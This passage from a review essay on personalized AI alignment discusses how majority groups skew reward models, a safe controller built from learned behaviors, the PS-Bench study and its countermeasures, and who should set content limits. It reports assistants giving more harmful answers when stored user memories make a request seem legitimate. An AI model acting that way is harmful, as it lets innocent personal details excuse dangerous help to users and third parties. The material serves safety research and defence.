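The reward model ranks the harmful answer U first, although most users prefer S. Such disagreement is plausible for AI assistants, since participants in Zheng and colleagues' study preferred full compliance even when they were assigned a malicious motive.

A second theorem concerns groups that supply too much of the data. If one group's share exceeds

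(n − 1) / (n + N),

the reward model adopts that group's entire ranking. Here n is the number of options. To find N, take each pair of options that users disagree about, count the options between them in the group's ranking, and use the smallest count. With 10 options and N = 0, the group needs more than 90% of the data. A smaller share can still do harm. In a simulation where the majority's preferred goal had ten times as much data as the others, the reward model overvalued that goal, though it still scored safe behavior above unsafe behavior.

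For this reason, Lin and Brown learn a set of behaviors that suit different users, then train a controller to choose among them for a new task, rather than adding the learned reward to the new task's reward. If every behavior in the set is safe, the controller has no unsafe options when it pursues the new task.

The next table shows averages over six simulated control tasks, such as moving quickly without breaking a speed limit. A task reward of 1 matches a reference method that knows the true safety rule, and a violation score of 1 matches a method that ignores safety.

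| Method | Task reward | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus learned crowd reward, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Controller choosing among learned behaviors (two versions) | 0.92–0.93 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Task reward plus a reward learned from safety-only labels | 1.04 | 0.01 |

The controller did better than the sum with the crowd reward, but the sum with separate safety labels did best. This is a reason to collect such labels where possible, as Dai and colleagues did. Randomly flipping some users' choices made the controller less safe but hardly changed its task reward, so anyone checking only task reward, the usual performance measure, would miss the problem.

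In the only language test, the system chose between two ready-made answers to a single question, and one simulated user supplied 80% of the preference data. The controller avoided harmful answers and earned a task reward of 0.75. Training on the task reward alone gave a reward of 0.95 but a violation score of 0.24. Lin and Brown call this a proof of concept, and it is too small to show whether the method would work for an assistant.

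### Memories can weaken safety while the weights stay fixed

User data that is kept out of the weights can still enter through the prompt. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* found that harmless memories alone can make an assistant less safe. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests in PS-Bench, the paper's test set, that got a harmful answer. Each memory system supplied three memories per request.

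| Policy | No memory | Mem0 | A-Mem | MemOS | LDAgent | MemU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 27.1 | 24.5 | 28.1 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1 | 26.8 | 29.7 | 28.7 | 28.1 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8 | 19.9 | 20.9 | 23.2 | 23.0 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6 | 14.0 | 22.2 | 18.5 | 15.3 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0 | 21.4 | 28.6 | 26.2 | 30.9 | 28.7 |

Every memory system made every policy less safe on average. Mem0, which stores relatively abstract memories, reduced safety the least in four of the five policies. The evidence that detailed memories reduce safety more is mixed. A-Mem, which keeps detailed records of events, reduced safety the least in GPT-4o, and the memory systems also differ in other ways.

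Harmful answers also became more common when more personal information was provided. With LDAgent and GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 25.1% with one memory to 31.2% with ten. Adding a description of the user's personality to three memories raised the rate from 28.1% to 33.6% with LDAgent, and from 28.7% to 35.4% with MemOS.

Remembered conversations about a theme such as money troubles increased harmful answers mainly to requests on related subjects. The study calls this "intent legitimation", meaning that a true and innocent detail about the user makes a harmful request look reasonable. In Qwen3-8B, memories also moved the internal states for harmful requests closer to those for harmless ones.

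A simple countermeasure worked fairly well. Before the assistant answered, a language model looked for memories that might seem to excuse the request and wrote a warning not to use them that way. With GPT-4o-mini and MemOS, the share of harmful answers fell from 28.7% to 19.6%, which is lower than the rate without memory. With A-Mem, it fell only from 29.7% to 24.1%, and the assistant became noticeably worse at answering questions about the user's past conversations.

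The study doesn't show how a separate safety model would respond to the same memories. If it reads them, it might make the same mistake. If it never reads them, it could miss real danger, since a question about sleeping pills is more worrying from someone who has mentioned suicidal thoughts. One possible compromise is to score each answer twice and keep the higher cost:

C = max(C without the profile, C with the profile).

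The profile could then make the judgment stricter but never looser. The nurse would still need a verified exception. Nobody appears to have tested this rule on a personalized reward model.

### Who decides where the limit is?

*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk et al., 2023) proposes three tiers of control. National or international rules set restrictions that neither the company providing the model nor its users can change. The company may add restrictions or requirements, and users can then tailor the model further.

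This fits a system of thresholds well. An answer would have to pass the legal limit, then the company's, then any limit the user had chosen, before the personal reward was considered. Each limit can only remove answers, so someone recovering from a gambling addiction could block betting tips, but no user could unlock an answer that the law or the company forbids.

OpenAI gives itself a more central role. Its Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. Under the October 2026 revision, explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should serve what people value within firm boundaries set by OpenAI. Earlier that year, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI expressed a wish for AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". Publishing the boundaries helps people understand them, but OpenAI still makes the final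 decision about what its rules allow.

Governments, companies and most users would choose the same limit on instructions for building a bomb, so it hardly matters who sets it. The choice matters more for subjects such as frank advice on illegal drugs, which some people consider dangerous and others lifesaving. A law would apply equally to every company, but a government could also use that power to suppress criticism. Companies can correct a bad limit faster, but they also profit from pleasing users. Users know their own circumstances best, but they may not bear the harm an answer does to others.

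Written rules also leave a lot to the judgment of the people who label the training data. Even with detailed guidelines, Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed on only about two thirds of safety judgments. The cost model reduces those disagreements to a single score for each answer, and the same threshold applies to every user. If companies published their safety models' scores for a set of borderline answers, users and regulators could see where the limit falls.
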